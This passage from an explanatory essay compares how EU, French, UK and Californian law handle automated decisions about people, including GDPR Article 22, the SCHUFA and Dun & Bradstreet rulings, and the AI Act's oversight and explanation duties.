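| **Solely automated?** | Yes | Yes, if no attendant takes part | Yes, if nobody assesses the application |
| **Legal or similarly significant effect?** | No | Rarely, since most passengers lose only some time or an extra fare | Yes; the GDPR's preamble gives refused online credit as an example |
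| **Result** | Article 22 doesn't apply | Article 22 doesn't normally apply | The bank needs an exception and must provide safeguards |

The gate that refuses passengers with high risk scores is a harder case. It uses personal data to predict how somebody will behave, and a commuter it turned away every morning could argue that the effect on her was significant. Explaining her score wouldn't take the decision outside Article 22, but having an attendant actually make the decision would.

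None of these steps depends on how the system works, so Article 22 treats a four-line scorecard the same as a neural network with a billion weights. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* compares Article 22 with the 1995 directive and finds that Article 22 looks stronger on paper, but the paper raises doubts about its impact in practice.

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR address opacity by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. So the GDPR requires both a human and an explanation, but only for these automated decisions. If a loan officer refuses Dana after properly considering her file, neither Article 22 nor the right to this information applies, even if the officer gives no reasons.

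### Who makes the decision when a bank buys a score?

In the SCHUFA case, which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked for information, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the bank had refused the loan.

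If the Court had agreed, the applicant might have been unable to get the logic behind the score from anyone. The bank that made the decision didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did, wouldn't have counted as the decision-maker. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

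The Court was interpreting a rule about automation, but it did so partly to stop people from losing their right to an explanation, so the case doesn't clearly support either hypothesis. The ruling also means that a bank can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee send the refusal.

### What a company must explain

The Court said more about explanations in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. According to *France*, a summary by the law firm Rödl & Partner, the customer complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its method. The agency partly refused, citing trade secrets, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the customer was entitled to know.

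The Court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a way that let the customer understand which personal data it had used and how. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because people couldn't follow either. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

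This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so it can leave out most of the rule behind a refusal. The requirement to explain what the agency "actually applied" should rule out false explanations, but it may be hard to enforce. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) shares Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations. He would allow full automation only with models that people can read, and never to predict what people will do.

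The Court also held that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This procedure might have helped Loomis, since an independent body could have examined the weights in COMPAS even if he never saw them.

### France makes an exception for algorithms it can explain

When France updated its law for the GDPR in 2018, parliament kept the 1978 rule that stopped courts from relying on automated profiles. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) restated it in almost the same words, along with a general restriction on other decisions based solely on automated processing.

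But the new law also let public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. Opponents challenged this, and in June 2018 the Constitutional Council upheld it on several conditions. The authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in terms she can understand, how the algorithm handled her case. If she appeals to the authority, it can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. It also can't base such decisions solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

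This is the clearest legal support for the opacity hypothesis. A French authority can fully automate a decision if it can explain the algorithm, but not if the algorithm changes in ways the authority doesn't control. However, the Council did not treat an explanation as a full substitute for a human, because it kept a human for appeals. Its ban on algorithms that revise their own rules might also still allow a model that learned its weights once and then stayed fixed, if the authority could explain the results.

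### When does a human count?

If a law applies only to solely automated decisions, an organisation can avoid it by adding a human, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much that human must do. In 1992 the European Commission thought an employer shouldn't reject a job applicant solely because of her score on a computerised psychological test, even if the employer formally made the decision. Bygrave's test for human involvement is whether anybody actively assessed the result before it became a decision.

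Europe's data protection authorities set a stricter test in their GDPR guidelines, *Lignes directrices relatives à la prise de décision individuelle automatisée* (Groupe de travail « Article 29 », 2018). The review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The clerk who approves hundreds of outputs a day would probably fail this test, as would a reviewer who sees only "high risk" beside a name.

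In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic, so it treated the removals as automated decisions.

These tests set a higher standard for the reviewer than the public seems to. In the 2026 experiments on courts, the fairness gap closed even when a judge gave an algorithm's recommendation only minimal scrutiny. A process could therefore reassure most people and still count as fully automated in law. But the legal tests cover only the reviewer's powers and effort, so a reviewer who passes them may still make as many mistakes as the machine.

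### The AI Act's separate duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight and explanation in separate articles. Both apply to high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. A human doesn't have to decide every case, but the overseer, unlike the applicant, needs to understand the system reasonably well.

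Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if a human made the decision, so it could help a loan applicant whose loan officer relied on a score but really decided for himself, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR would not.

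According to the Act's preamble, "AI" should not include systems that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside this definition, whereas Article 22 does not distinguish between such systems and learned models. A law limited to learned models can miss a bad rule that anybody could understand, although legislators had good reason to think that these models raise special problems.

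Organisations don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July, postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86's starting date is less clear because it is in a different chapter from those duties. But since it covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect before the rules that define them apply.

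The amending law did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate change, which would let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Dana's bank could then automate its lending without having to show that automation was necessary, although she could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

### Britain and California

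The UK has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to make most significant automated decisions, although tight restrictions remain for sensitive data. They must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest them and get a human to intervene. The Act also writes the regulators' test into law by counting a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement".

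British public bodies have a further problem, because general public law requires them to consider all relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, gives the example of a spousal visa application, where the official must consider the applicant's relationship but not her hair colour. If an opaque system made the decision, a court might be unable to tell whether hair colour had affected it. Where the authority has to give reasons, it might be unable to give adequate ones.

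A human reviewer wouldn't necessarily solve this, because an official who relies on a faulty output can also make an unlawful decision. The discussion paper contrasts AI with human officials, whom a court can ask what they took into account. That is an advantage, but Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that their answers won't always be accurate.

The discussion paper makes no proposals for reform, but the Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector. According to the programme, no specific legal framework governs these decisions, and it is still unclear when public bodies may lawfully automate the powers that Parliament gave them. The project could lead to a general framework, changes for particular departments, or a guide to best practice.

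In September 2026 California took a more direct approach and banned employers from firing workers by AI alone. Most Californian employees work "at will", so a manager can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, but the ban applies even if the AI can explain its decision. Of all these laws, this one fits the human-absence hypothesis best, though it supports the hypothesis only for a decision that can cost somebody their income.

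The table shows what each law requires when it applies.

| Law | Requires | How |
|---|---|---|
| **France, 1978** | Both | An automated profile can't be the only basis for judging conduct; people can know and dispute the reasoning |
| **US credit law, since 1976** | An explanation | Lenders must give specific reasons, whoever or whatever decided |
| **EU directive, 1995** | Both | A qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and a right to know their logic |
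| **GDPR, since 2018** | Both | Human intervention on request in most permitted cases, and meaningful information about the logic |
| **French administrative decisions, since 2018** | Both | An explanation of the algorithm, and a human if the person appeals |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Both | People able to oversee the system, and an explanation on request for many decisions |
| **UK Act, 2025** | Both | Information about the decision, and human intervention on request |
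| **California's firing ban, 2026** | A human | AI alone can't make the decision; the ban doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain it |
| **Any of these, for an ordinary thermostat** | Neither | It makes no significant decision about a person |
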